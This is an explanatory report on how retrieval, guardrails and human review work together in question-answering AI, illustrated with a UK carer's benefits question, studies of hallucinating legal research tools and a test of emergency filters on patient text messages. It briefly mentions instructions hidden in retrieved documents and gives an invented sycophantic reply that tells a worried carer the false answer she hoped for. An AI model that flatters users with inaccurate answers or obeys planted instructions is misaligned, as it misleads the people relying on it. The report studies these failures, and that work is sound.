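# Combining retrieval, guardrails and human review in AI systems that answer questions

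## The three controls and the two kinds of quality

Hospitals, government departments and companies increasingly let AI systems answer questions from patients, citizens and customers. These systems are built around a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a passage one word fragment at a time. The model writes fluently on almost any subject, even when it is wrong. On its own, it lacks access to an organisation's current rules, prices or clinical advice.

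Organisations therefore add three controls to the model. In retrieval-augmented generation, or retrieval for short, the system looks up passages in a set of documents, called the knowledge base, and the model writes its answer from those passages. The usefulness of the knowledge base depends on curation, which means choosing, dating, ranking, correcting and removing documents. A guardrail is an automatic check that blocks, changes or redirects a user's message or the system's answer. In human review, a person checks an answer either before release, while the user waits, or after release, when the reviewer can at best send the user a correction. Escalation means passing a question or answer from the system to a person, or from one reviewer to a more senior one.

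### One question, step by step

An invented carer in Leeds asks a benefits office an ordinary question: "Can I still claim this benefit if my pay rises?" She looks after her mother and receives Carer's Allowance, a weekly British payment to people who spend at least 35 hours a week caring for someone. Her employer has offered a raise that would bring her pay to £207 a week after tax and National Insurance. Out of that she pays £8 a week into a pension.

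According to the page *Carer's Allowance* on GOV.UK, the British government's website, her earnings must be £204 a week or less after tax, National Insurance and expenses, and half of her pension contributions count as an expense. Her £207 therefore becomes £203, and she keeps the allowance. Without those contributions she would lose all of it, because earning one penny over the limit costs a carer the whole week's payment, according to Liz Sayce's government-commissioned *Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments* (2025). Her question contains none of these facts.

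Her message first passes through an input guardrail. This may be a simple list of barred words, as in *DCD* (2026), a design for controlled retrieval, or a classifier that sorts messages by topic. Some systems answer certain messages at this point without any model. In *RAGAL* (2026), a support assistant at a government agency, fixed code handles questions about the assistant's identity and requests for live data. Health services add a check for emergencies. *A Safety-First Gateway Architecture for Trusted Public Health Resource Navigation* (Torkian and Zhou, 2026) describes an assistant for maternal and child health in South Carolina that returns a set message in an emergency. The prototype relies on instructions to the language model rather than a separate filter, so the check works only as far as the model follows them.

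An input check can use only the words of the message. They show that the carer is asking about benefits and is not in danger, but not which benefit "this" refers to. That matters because, according to Sayce, 70% of people on Carer's Allowance also claim Universal Credit or another means-tested benefit, and the rules differ. GOV.UK's page on *Universal Credit* says the payment falls by 55p for every £1 earned, with no sudden stop. The check also runs before the search fetches any documents, so it cannot catch an instruction hidden in one of them, as Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026) point out in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*.

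Any such check misses some real problems and flags some harmless cases. Its sensitivity is the share of real problems it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless cases it lets through. A filter strict enough to catch every emergency may well tell a carer to call an ambulance when she mentions that her mother had a heart attack last year.

The system then searches the knowledge base. Many systems run one search for similar meaning and another for shared words, then merge the rankings. *Governed Sovereign RAG for Public Administration* (Cruz Degante, 2026) describes an assistant for citizens of the Mexican state of Tlaxcala in which a record gets 1/(60 + its rank) from each search, plus bonuses for features such as a matching title. The title bonus alone can exceed the points from both ranks combined. Without bonuses, a record ranked third for meaning and fifth for wording scores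 1/63 + 1/65, or about 0.031, so it ranks above a record that is first for meaning and fortieth for wording, which scores about 0.026. The score does not measure whether a record is true or still in force.

Curation has to deal with official pages that are outdated or misleading, as the sources on Carer's Allowance show. An undated page on the government's grant-finding site shares the current page's title, *Carer's Allowance*, and describes the earnings limit in nearly the same words, but still gives it as £132. Sorting by date would not solve the problem, because recent official pages can mislead too. HM Treasury's recent *Everyday fixes to make life easier for millions of Britons* includes the line "Unpaid carers no longer left worse off simply for earning more". An assistant that retrieved this as a current rule would mislead the carer. The government does plan to replace the sudden cut-off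 with a gradual one, but the new system will not be fully in operation until 2030, according to LBC's *Carer's Allowance to be abolished, says Business Secretary* (2026).

A document can also be wrong even when it is current and official. In *Unpaid carers impacted by unclear guidance to have debts cancelled*, the Department for Work and Pensions conceded that its guidance from 2015 to 2025 on fluctuating earnings was unclear and did not accurately reflect the law. A system that retrieved only from official sources would have passed the error on to everyone who asked about such earnings.

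Before drafting an answer, the Tlaxcala system chooses between answering, asking and abstaining. It abstains if the question belongs to another level of government or if no record matches well. If the best match is weak, or another record scores at least half as high, it offers the citizen a menu of candidates. Otherwise it answers. A check like this would probably catch the ambiguity in "this benefit", because pages on both Carer's Allowance and Universal Credit would score well. But because it compares documents' scores, it doesn't detect missing facts about the person. Once the carer picks Carer's Allowance, one page would score well above the rest, and the system would answer without asking about her pension.

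For the draft, the model receives one continuous text: the operator's standing instructions, the carer's question and the passages from the search. Nothing in that text reliably separates instructions from material, which is why a hidden command in a document is dangerous. There are more ordinary ways to go wrong too. Many systems cut documents into short passages before storing them, so the £204 limit can arrive without the paragraph on pension contributions. (Tlaxcala's stores each procedure whole.)

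Darapaneni and colleagues use two measures to find the source of a wrong answer. Context recall measures whether the retrieved passages contain what the answer needed, and faithfulness measures whether those passages support the answer. If the search didn't return the necessary passage, the fault lies in the search or the documents, even if the draft is faithful to the passages it was given. If the passage was returned and the draft contradicts it, the fault lies with the model or its instructions. If both measures look fine and the answer still seems wrong, a person has to check the answer and the scoring, because the mistake may be in the scoring.

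An output guardrail then checks the draft for groundedness, the degree to which the retrieved passages support its claims. Tlaxcala's guardrail checks only fees and periods of validity, each of which must appear in the retrieved record. The one in *DCD* is built for speed. It analyses the first 150 tokens (word fragments) while the answer is still streaming and decides whether to display or block the response, leaving later errors to other safeguards.

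A numerical check would stop a draft with an invented limit of £240. It would pass £132 if the search had fetched the old page. It would also pass a draft that left out pension contributions, because it tests only the figures that are there. Torkian and Zhou describe source attribution as a way to trace an answer, not as a guarantee that the answer is correct. An output check examines only text, so it cannot test whether the carer accepts the raise or turns it down after reading.

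Some systems also pass questions to a person. *RAGAL* uses four tiers: templates for routine requests, a single pass of retrieval and drafting for most questions, a larger model for hard ones, and finally a handoff to a human. The system picks the tier by how similar a new question is to past solved ones. This takes almost no computation, but a very familiar question, such as the carer's, looks easy by that measure even when the situation is unusual.

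A reviewer works from what the interface shows, in the time the job allows. A reviewer who sees only the question and the draft has to remember the limit, but can check it if the source passages are shown too. Neither screen includes the carer's payslip. A good benefits adviser would want to write back and ask, but a tool that offers only approval or editing doesn't allow that. Reviewers are also prone to automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough.

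### Information quality and interaction quality

Information quality is whether an answer is accurate, complete, current and supported by its sources. Interaction quality is whether the exchange draws out the relevant information, suits the user, conveys uncertainty and leads to a sound next step. An answer can have high information quality and poor interaction quality, or the reverse.

Suppose the assistant replies: "Yes, you can work and claim Carer's Allowance. The most you can earn is £204 a week after tax, National Insurance and expenses." The reply is correct and its source is current. The carer in Leeds compares £204 with her £207, does not realise that her pension contributions count as an expense, and turns down a raise she could have accepted. Another carer, on the same pay but with no pension, assumes that earning £3 over the limit will cost a few pounds, when it costs the whole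 allowance, now £86.45 a week. If nobody notices for a year, the debt comes to about £4,500.

Something similar happened without any AI. In 2025 GOV.UK stated that the department might average carers' weekly earnings, and Sayce found that many carers reasonably took this to mean that a week of high earnings and a week of low earnings would balance out. But internal guidance was so restrictive that, according to staff, averaging never or virtually never happened.

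It is partly right to call such an answer incomplete, and so a failure of information. Any answer on this subject should probably include the three points that Centre for Care's *Welfare rights advisers navigating the welfare benefits system* (2026) presents together: the limit, the duty to notify the department on passing it, and the loss of the whole benefit for going a penny over. Beyond those points, whether an answer is complete depends on the reader. A reply with every rule from GOV.UK's page would make it hard for the carer in Leeds to find the one line about pensions that she needs, and the assistant can pick out that line only by asking her.

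Now suppose the system replies, "Congratulations on the raise! Please don't worry, you won't suddenly lose your benefit. It just goes down by 55p for every extra £1 you earn." This reply is warm, short and easy to follow, and it addresses the user's worry, but it is false for Carer's Allowance. The 55p rule belongs to Universal Credit, so if the system wrongly retrieved a Universal Credit page, a groundedness check against that page might well pass the reply.

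A published scheme for monitoring language models in medicine separates these properties. In *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2026) propose that hospitals monitor models by capability, such as summarising, translating or clinical reasoning, rather than by task, because one weakness may appear in many tasks but be too rare in each to notice. In their example, a model occasionally drops information from discharge summaries, visit notes and patient instructions. The hospital has to pool results from all three to see that the omissions occur when the input is too long.

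For each capability, they choose from nine dimensions. Accuracy covers factual correctness and faithfulness to the input. Reasoning covers the logic and clinical soundness of the output, and style covers its clarity, readability and tone. Sycophancy, which they define as excessive agreeableness at the expense of accuracy or safety, is grouped with refusal behaviour. The remaining five are robustness to changes in input, equity between groups of patients, end-user preferences, toxicity, and process measures such as cost and delay. Guardrails are among the capabilities to monitor. To keep the work manageable, automated measures, including a second language model as judge, screen outputs often and cheaply, and people review the flagged cases.

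The false reply about 55p would score well on style but badly on accuracy, and perhaps on sycophancy too, since it gives a worried person the answer she hoped for. A single satisfaction score could hide these differences. The accurate reply about £204 is harder to score because none of the nine dimensions directly measures what a reader understood or did next. The closest, end-user preference, relies on how often people edit, accept or escalate an output, and automation bias leads people to accept many outputs they should not. The scheme is a proposal without data, and Kellogg and colleagues acknowledge that many of its dimensions still need human judgement and that nobody has yet settled the thresholds for an alarm.

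### The forms a response can take

Presentation is the form in which the system gives a response, together with its wording and timing. A full answer is only one option.

| Form | What the carer might receive |
|---|---|
| Full answer | The limit, the expenses that count, the penny-over rule and the duty to report |
| Partial answer | The £204 limit, with a note that the reply does not cover expenses |
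| Clarifying question | "Which benefit do you get, and do you pay into a pension?" |
| Warning | An answer that opens with the risk of losing the whole payment |
| Unverified label | An answer with a note that no member of staff has checked it yet |
| Referral | Contact details for the benefit office or a welfare rights adviser |
| Refusal | A statement that the assistant does not discuss individual claims |

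Designers can combine these, and small choices within each one matter. Readers may stop before they reach a warning in the last line, and a carefully reviewed answer that arrives on Thursday doesn't help a carer who had to reply to her employer on Wednesday.

The choice depends on risk, the user, uncertainty and institutional responsibility. Risk is the harm that a wrong or misread answer could do and how easily anyone could undo it. A £3 misunderstanding costs little under Universal Credit but a great deal under Carer's Allowance, so two identically worded questions can need different treatment. Torkian and Zhou limit their assistant by subject. It helps people find health resources but does not offer diagnosis, treatment or dosage advice.

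Users need different answers because they differ in what they already know, what language they read easily and whether they can act on a referral. A welfare rights adviser may want only the limit, while a tired carer may need to know who to ring. Uncertainty can be about the documents, the person's circumstances or the rule itself. A clarifying question helps when the carer knows the missing fact, but a warning or a referral is more honest when the guidance misstates the law.

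Institutional responsibility concerns who has the authority to give an answer and who bears the consequences if it is wrong. In Mexico, according to Cruz Degante, the law makes public bodies liable for misinforming citizens about fees and requirements, so the Tlaxcala assistant favours fixed templates over free writing. In Britain, carers bore the cost of unclear guidance for years, having to repay the allowance, often with a £50 penalty. The Department for Work and Pensions will now review more than 200,000 cases and expects that around 25,000 carers could have debts reduced or cancelled, or get money back.

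## Retrieval without further checks: AI legal research tools

American lawyers look up cases and statutes mainly through Westlaw, owned by Thomson Reuters, and LexisNexis. Both services index decisions by subject and flag those that later courts have overruled, so their libraries are about as well curated as any knowledge base a benefits office could hope for. Since late 2023 both companies have sold assistants that search these libraries and write answers with linked citations. The companies disclose little about any automatic checks in these products, and only the lawyer who asked for an answer reviews it. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", where "hallucination" is the common word for false text that a language model produces.

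### The Stanford test of 2024

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested such claims in *Hallucination-Free?*. They ran the study between March and May 2024, and it appeared in a journal in 2025. They registered their 202 questions in advance so that they could not pick the ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exams. Seventy were about law that varies by place or time, such as a rule on which regional courts disagree. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 assumed something false about the law. The researchers put each question to Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters tool that searches only practice guides by the company's own lawyers. For comparison, they also asked GPT-4, which had no library to search.

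Legal experts scored every answer by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source for something the source does not support. Correct answers that cited valid support counted as accurate, while refusals and answers that gave no source for their main claims counted as incomplete. This standard is stricter than a groundedness check, since an answer that faithfully repeats an overruled case counts as a hallucination. However, a true answer to half the question still counted as correct.

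| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

GPT-4 hallucinated more often than any of the three legal tools, so retrieval helped. But direct answers from Westlaw's assistant and Ask Practical Law AI were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave them more chances to contain an error. The questions were deliberately hard, so the rates do not show how often a law firm's everyday queries would go wrong.

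### Newer tests

These figures are out of date. LexisNexis released a new version of its assistant within weeks of the test, and GPT-4, which Westlaw's assistant appears to have used, has had many successors. However, *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of hallucinated citations did not consistently fall.

The results in *VLAIR* (2025), by the AI evaluation company Vals AI, look much better. The study put 200 questions from law firms to three smaller legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), to ChatGPT with web search, and to lawyers working without generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without knowing who or what had written them. All four products scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy. On a combined score that also covered citations and clarity, they scored 74% to 78%, compared with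 69% for the lawyers.

Accuracy in that test is an average of marks from 0 to 3, so 80% does not mean that four in five answers were error-free. The questions also named the jurisdiction to search, which removed a common source of mistakes. Neither Westlaw nor LexisNexis appears in the results. Vals AI lets vendors withdraw before publication, and according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), at least one major vendor took part and then did not want its results published.

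Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, did test the market leaders, on a narrower task. They asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in the American states and compared the answers with a survey by government attorneys. Answering yes every time would have scored 50%. Westlaw's survey tool scored 58% and Lexis+ AI 64%. Westlaw's tool erred mainly by answering yes when the answer was no, which it did 596 times, whereas Lexis+ AI erred mainly by missing provisions, finding only 29% of those it should have. On a sample of 24 questions, Lexis+ AI changed half of its answers when the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all fifty.

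STARA, an academic tool that reads the statutes together with their definitions and cross-references, scored 83%. When the researchers checked its 181 apparent false positives, they found that 135 were real provisions that the government's attorneys had missed, which raised its score to 92%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the commercial tools. Some of the researchers had helped build STARA, they fully corrected the answer key only for its results, and Westlaw's tool accepted at most 300 characters, so they had to cut the background to each question. But correcting the key would probably not have raised Westlaw's score much, because only five of a sample of 47 of its apparent false positives proved right.

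None of this shows how often the two leaders' current assistants answer ordinary open questions incorrectly. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) says that independent studies of legal AI are slow to appear and that each covers particular tools on a particular task at one point in time. In August 2026, *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) still quoted the one-in-six error rate from 2024.

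### How an answer goes wrong

Magesh and colleagues compared the documents each tool retrieved with the text it produced. The search had missed the most relevant sources in 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers and 20% of Westlaw's. Reasoning errors contributed to 28% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers and 61% of Westlaw's. Better search would therefore have helped Lexis+ AI far more than Westlaw.

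**The search finds the wrong passage.** When asked to define the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns defendants who plead a mistake of fact, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated concept with a similar name. Sometimes the question does not contain the words needed to find the right material. One bar exam question asked whether a court should grant an airline's motion to dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash. Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, but answering the question required negligence law.

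Vals AI describes a question about a "sponsor" who sells through an "unlicensed broker". The question concerned securities, but some of the products answered as if it were about real estate. The lawyers scored 100% on it, while the products scored between 3% and 80%. A clarifying question would have resolved the ambiguity, but the test allowed no follow-up.

**The model misreads the right passage.** Westlaw's assistant cited *Bragg v. Linden Research*, a case about the online game Second Life, to show that the court recognised players' full intellectual property rights in what they created. The passage describes an announcement by the defendant, the game's maker. Judgments contain many sentences that the court does not endorse, including the parties' arguments and rulings it is about to reverse, and a model can easily mistake one of them for the law. Models can misread statutes too. In the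 unemployment insurance test, Westlaw's tool read laws that let states deduct child support from a claimant's payments as permission to deduct overpaid food stamps.

**AI legal research tools can present outdated law as current.** Lexis+ AI presented a California rule from *Arturo D.*, on searching a car for the driver's documents, as good law, but the case it cited in support had overruled *Arturo D.* Editors' flags on overruled cases do not always prevent such errors. Westlaw's assistant repeatedly stated rules from overruled cases without any citation. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the system added citations after writing the text and left out the flagged cases. If so, the flag removed the citation that gave readers their best chance of catching the error.

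Old statutes may also stay in the code long after they stop applying to new claims. STARA gave a formula for weekly benefits in Michigan that covers only benefit years beginning before October 2000. The answer included the date, so a careful reader could have noticed that the formula no longer applied to new claims.

**The citation is real but does not support the claim.** In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, examined briefs that a lawyer had drafted with CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI platform. One brief claimed that the court had reversed a longer sentence in an earlier case, *Washington*, and included a quotation from that decision. The case exists, but it does not contain the quotation, and the court had upheld the longer sentence. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) similarly said that the Westlaw and Lexis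 assistants often cited cases that did not support the stated principle.

Checking that a cited case exists does not show whether it supports the claim. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes testing the link between each important claim and the legal authority cited for it, including whether the authority applies in the relevant jurisdiction, on the relevant date and at the relevant stage of a case.

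**A tool can miss a rule because its library is incomplete, and the answer may not show this.** For the unemployment insurance test, STARA searched only statutes. Utah, Oregon and Nevada let some claimants look for part-time work under regulations or agency policy, so STARA found no rule for those states. A reader who receives a plain "no" cannot tell whether the rule does not exist or the library does not contain it. A system can instead report that it could not find the right documents, as Midpage and ChatGPT each did on eight questions in Vals AI's test.

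Demir measured how often language models fill such a gap with a wrong answer. The test used 5,314 passages from court opinions, each citing a case, with the case's holding (the point of law it decided) removed. The models had to pick the right holding from a list or choose "none of these". In 1,670 items, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case. Six general language models picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those items.

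When the right holding was missing, Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text, chose a wrong one in only 30% of items. But it also chose "none" in 26% of the items where the right holding was present, while the language models did so in fewer than 8%. When Demir accepted the best language model's answer only if a model of Jev's type agreed, and sent the rest to a person, wrong citations fell by half. The language models ran on low reasoning settings and without a search tool, so a full research product might do better or worse.

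### Why citations raise trust faster than accuracy

A reader can quickly see that an answer has a citation, that the link opens and that the case carries no warning flag, but must read the case to find out whether it supports the answer. Because retrieval reliably supplies the features that are quick to check, a wrong answer can look well supported. Portincasa, Khalil and colleagues (2026) call this apparent transparency in *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care*.

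Lexis+ AI gave one answer that relied on overruled law but would have passed every quick check. It stated that courts judge abortion restrictions by whether they place an "undue burden" on the patient, and cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that no court had overturned and that had a positive symbol beside it. The answer drew on the description in *Reynolds* of an older decision, *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022.

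Vals AI's scores suggest the same thing. The legal products scored six points higher than ChatGPT on citation quality, but both scored about 80% on accuracy. Access to specialised databases seems to have improved the citations without making more of the answers correct. Neither Vals AI nor Magesh and colleagues measured how much readers trusted the answers, so the effect on trust is still an inference from how people check them.

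A medical review reports a similar split between how users receive an answer and whether it is right. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease* (Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies and concluded that retrieval improved usability without improving accuracy. Only one of those studies tested retrieval. In it, 20 caregivers of people with dementia rated an assistant built on GPT-4 with retrieval at 83.8 on a usability questionnaire, against 72.5 for ChatGPT-3.5. The two systems used different models, so the newer model may explain some or all of the gain. The review gives only usability results from that study, so it is weak evidence that retrieval leaves accuracy unchanged. It does show that caregivers can find an assistant more informative without evidence that its answers are more often correct.

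Accurate text with a sound citation can still mislead, as the £204 reply misled the carer in Leeds. Portincasa and colleagues mention answers that leave out contrary evidence, reinforce what a patient already assumes or fail to convey how common a risk is.

### Court filings and the duty to verify

In the best-known case of invented citations, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they cited decisions made up by ChatGPT, which is not a legal research tool. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a worldwide list of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material. The list had 1,455 entries in mid-May 2026 and, according to Demir, 2,203 by 19 October, including 1,264 from 2026. In 933 of the matters, someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support.

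The list does not measure how often retrieval fails, because Afane and colleagues attribute most of the reported incidents to consumer chatbots and the list can include only cases in which a court noticed the problem. But some cases now involve professional tools. Besides *Farris*, Demir cites an October 2026 ruling on filings whose author admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

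False cases can also get into the libraries. The judge in *Mata* attached one of the invented decisions to his opinion as a warning. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis both loaded the full text of the invented decision, then removed it within days. Both now put a notice on decisions that discuss suspect citations and try to keep those citations from linking to anything. By June 2026, Lexis had such notices on 889 decisions and Westlaw on 797.

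Thomson Reuters calls these errors and the resulting sanctions easily avoidable if lawyers understand the tools and verify all material before filing, as they have always had to do. LexisNexis has said that it promises hallucination-free linked citations, not perfection. The courts also make lawyers responsible for verification. The Sixth Circuit wrote that this duty applies whatever tool a lawyer uses, even one from a trusted legal publisher.

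This is a sound rule of professional conduct, but as a safety control it assumes, first, that lawyers will spend the time to check. Magesh and colleagues point out that checking every proposition by hand reduces the savings that justified buying the tool. The lawyer in *Farris* had practised for 40 years and worked on the AI draft for six hours, but the false quotations still reached the court. He lost his fee, and his client had to wait for a new lawyer to file new briefs.

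Checking an answer's citations also doesn't reveal what the answer leaves out. When Afane and colleagues asked which states may deduct food stamp debts from unemployment payments, Lexis+ AI left Alabama off its list, although an Alabama statute allows it. Even after confirming every citation in that answer, a lawyer would have to repeat the survey to discover the omission.

Finally, it assumes that the user is a lawyer. Of the 1,058 American cases on Charlotin's list at the start of June 2026, about 60% involved people representing themselves, according to UNC Law Library. Many of them would struggle to judge whether a decision supports a claim, even with the full text. Patients and benefit claimants face much the same problem when they follow a link to a clinical guideline or regulations.

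## Automated filters with and without a reviewer: patients' text messages in three US states

A clinic that takes questions by text message has less time than a lawyer checking a doubtful answer, because someone must notice quickly when a message describes an emergency. Medical assistants usually read the messages first and pass some to a doctor. Clinics short of such staff could use an automatic filter to pick out the emergencies. Such a filter is an input guardrail, meaning that it screens what patients send rather than what a system answers. Testing it therefore does not show how well a filter would catch bad answers.

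Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, tested thirteen such filters on 2,000 real messages. The messages came from 1,679 Medicaid patients in Virginia, Washington and Ohio, who wrote to the same care network between January 2023 and November 2025. Medicaid is the American public health insurance for people with low incomes. The researchers left out purely administrative messages, such as appointment requests.

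Three physicians labelled each message without seeing the tools' results or, at first, each other's labels. The majority decided whether the message described a hazard, such as a heart problem or a child's overdose, and a senior physician settled any remaining splits. They found 165 hazardous messages, about one in twelve. Before the physicians settled their differences, their agreement was 0.82 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement, so most messages were probably clear enough for a doctor to judge.

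To work without a physician, a tool had to reach 0.80 on both sensitivity and specificity. The researchers based this threshold on IDx-DR, an autonomous system for diagnosing diabetic eye disease, which had a sensitivity of 0.872 and a specificity of 0.907 in the trial that led to its US approval.

### Thirteen tools on the same messages

Seven of the tools use hand-written rules or conventional machine learning. The rules look for keywords and patterns. Logistic regression weighs the words in a message, and XGBoost combines many small decision trees that work on a numerical summary of the message's meaning. The "constellation" classifier sorts messages by type of hazard, and ActionHead recommends one of eight actions, from self-care to emergency services. The remaining two tools are settings of one controller, whose training penalised a missed hazard 25 times as heavily as a false alarm.

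The other six are Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each with and without retrieval. These were frontier models, the most capable general language models of their time, and their instructions were to put safety first and escalate when in doubt. The table gives the results without retrieval.

| Tool | Hazards caught, of 165 | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 160 | 0.970 | 0.093 |
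| Controller, reward setting | 154 | 0.933 | 0.088 |
| ActionHead | 70 | 0.424 | 0.802 |
| XGBoost | 70 | 0.424 | 0.724 |
| GPT-5.5 | 53 | 0.321 | 0.863 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 0.297 | 0.871 |
| Constellation classifier | 11 | 0.067 | 0.972 |
| Hand-written rules | 10 | 0.061 | 0.983 |
| Controller, sensitivity setting | 4 | 0.024 | 0.997 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 0.018 | 0.995 |

The hand-written rules missed 155 of the 165 hazards. In an invented example, a rule that looks for "chest pain" would miss "chest been real tight since last nite". This failure is easy to miss if you look only at overall accuracy. The rules classified 90.7% of messages correctly, but a filter that never flagged anything would have been right on 91.8%, because so few messages are hazardous.

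Most of the conventional tools give each message a score and flag it if the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more hazards and raises more false alarms. Logistic regression caught almost every hazard by flagging 913 of every 1,000 messages. The researchers fixed their thresholds in advance on a separate batch of messages, and the controller setting intended for high sensitivity then caught only four hazards.

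Better thresholds would not have solved the problem. The best balance any single tool could reach was XGBoost's, with a sensitivity of 0.594 and a specificity of 0.592. Given a random hazardous message and a random harmless one, XGBoost scores the hazardous one higher about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The ranking in the table does not compare types of tool on equal terms, because the researchers fitted the conventional tools to labelled messages from the same network but gave the language models in the table no examples. They also tried only one set of instructions per model, and later models may do better. Every tool had to judge a single message on arrival, without the follow-up question a nurse might ask.

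### Retrieval helped only with scripted cases

Unusually, the system in this study retrieved labelled messages rather than medical guidance. It searched 1,280 messages that physicians had already labelled, picked the eight most similar (some hazardous, some harmless) and showed them to the language model with their labels. The researchers tested this on the real messages and on 41 scenarios that physicians had written, 27 of them hazardous. The figures below are sensitivities.

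| Model | Scripted, no retrieval | Scripted, with retrieval | Real, no retrieval | Real, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.815 | 1.000 | 0.297 | 0.218 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.852 | 1.000 | 0.321 | 0.261 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.296 | 0.741 | 0.018 | 0.024 |

With retrieval, Claude and GPT-5.5 caught every hazard in the scripted cases but missed about three in four in real messages, so a hospital that tested only on scripted cases would have overestimated how many hazards they catch. Retrieval also reduced both models' false alarms. Claude's false alarms fell from 237 to 151, but the number of hazards it caught also fell, from 49 to 36, so the retrieved examples seem mainly to have made it flag messages less often.

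Basu and colleagues suggest that the search finds useful examples for textbook cases but not for messages full of slang, abbreviations and unstated context. Their measurements support this only for slang, which appeared in 59% of real messages and 20% of scripted ones. Abbreviations and unstated context were more common in the scripted messages. The labelled examples also came from the same network as the real messages, so the two should have been fairly similar. A simpler explanation is that the scripted cases were easier because they represented typical emergencies.

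Artificial cases can also mislead in the other direction. *MedGuardBench* (2026) tested medical guardrail models on data from real patients, which had far fewer details filled in than the synthetic training profiles. The trained models named the relevant hazard but flagged too many patients who were not at risk. Untrained models gave better verdicts but did not name any hazard.

### Joining checks by AND or OR

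The effect of adding a second filter to a weak one depends on the rule that combines them. Under an OR rule, the system flags a message if either filter does, so it catches every hazard that either one catches but also produces the false alarms of both. Under an AND rule, the system flags a message only if both filters do, so it misses any hazard that either one misses, and its sensitivity cannot exceed that of the less sensitive filter.

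In the study, Claude caught 49 hazards, while logistic regression caught 160 and missed five. Under AND, which flags a message only when both filters flag it, the pair could therefore catch between 44 and 49. They caught 48, one fewer than Claude alone, and specificity rose only from Claude's 0.871 to 0.875.

OR helps only if the second filter catches hazards that the first one misses. Joining Claude and Gemini by OR caught 49 hazards, the same number as Claude alone, because Claude had already flagged all three of Gemini's. AND makes more sense when both filters catch nearly everything. The controller at its reward setting caught 154 hazards and logistic regression caught 160, and requiring both to agree still caught 151. Specificity roughly doubled, from about 0.09 to 0.167, but remained very low.

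Basu and colleagues also drew on three published frameworks for the safety of health AI to build a guardrail with four parts:

- instructions that tell the language model to put clinical safety first
- a content-moderation filter on incoming messages
- retrieval of labelled examples
- a classifier that must also flag a message before the language model's flag counts

In the test, the guardrail's four layers acted as two. The researchers assumed that the moderation filter would let every clinical message through, so it had no effect. The instructions and the retrieval belonged to a single tool, Claude with retrieval, which caught 36 hazards. The researchers combined this tool with the classifier using AND, so the guardrail caught a hazard only when both flagged it. Whichever classifier they chose, it could not catch more than those 36, a sensitivity of 0.218. With ActionHead as the classifier,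 it caught 23.

The researchers tried seven classifiers in the fourth position, and none brought the guardrail near the target. An OR rule would have caught more hazards with the same parts but raised more false alarms. The researchers also tried 217 other combinations, mostly forms of voting, and all 156 ordered pairs of tools under AND. None reached 0.80 on both sensitivity and specificity. The best balance came from flagging a message when at least three of the thirteen tools did, which gave a sensitivity of 0.685 and a specificity of 0.575.

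### What the reviewer has to read

Under the study's second target, the filter only has to catch 80% of hazards, and a clinician reads every message it flags. Two arrangements met this target. One uses logistic regression with a threshold that gives a sensitivity of 0.855 and a specificity of 0.282. The other sends a message to a clinician if two or more of the thirteen tools flag it.

Based on these figures, the first arrangement produces a workload of about 729 alerts per 1,000 messages. On average, 82.5 of those messages are hazardous and 917.5 are harmless. The filter flags 0.855 × 82.5, or about 70.5, of the hazardous ones and misses about 12. It also flags 0.718 × 917.5, or about 659, of the harmless ones.

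| Per 1,000 messages | Logistic regression | Two or more tools | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages the clinician reads | 729 | 878 | 1,000 |
| Hazards among them | 70.5 | 77.5 | 82.5 |
| False alarms | 659 | 800 | 917.5 |
| Messages set aside | 271 | 122 | 0 |
| Hazards among those | 12 | 5 | 0 |

In both arrangements, fewer than one alert in ten points to a real hazard. The unflagged messages are not very safe either, since with logistic regression one in 23 of them is hazardous, compared with one in twelve overall. A clinician who read 729 messages chosen at random would find about 60 hazards, only about ten fewer than with the filter.

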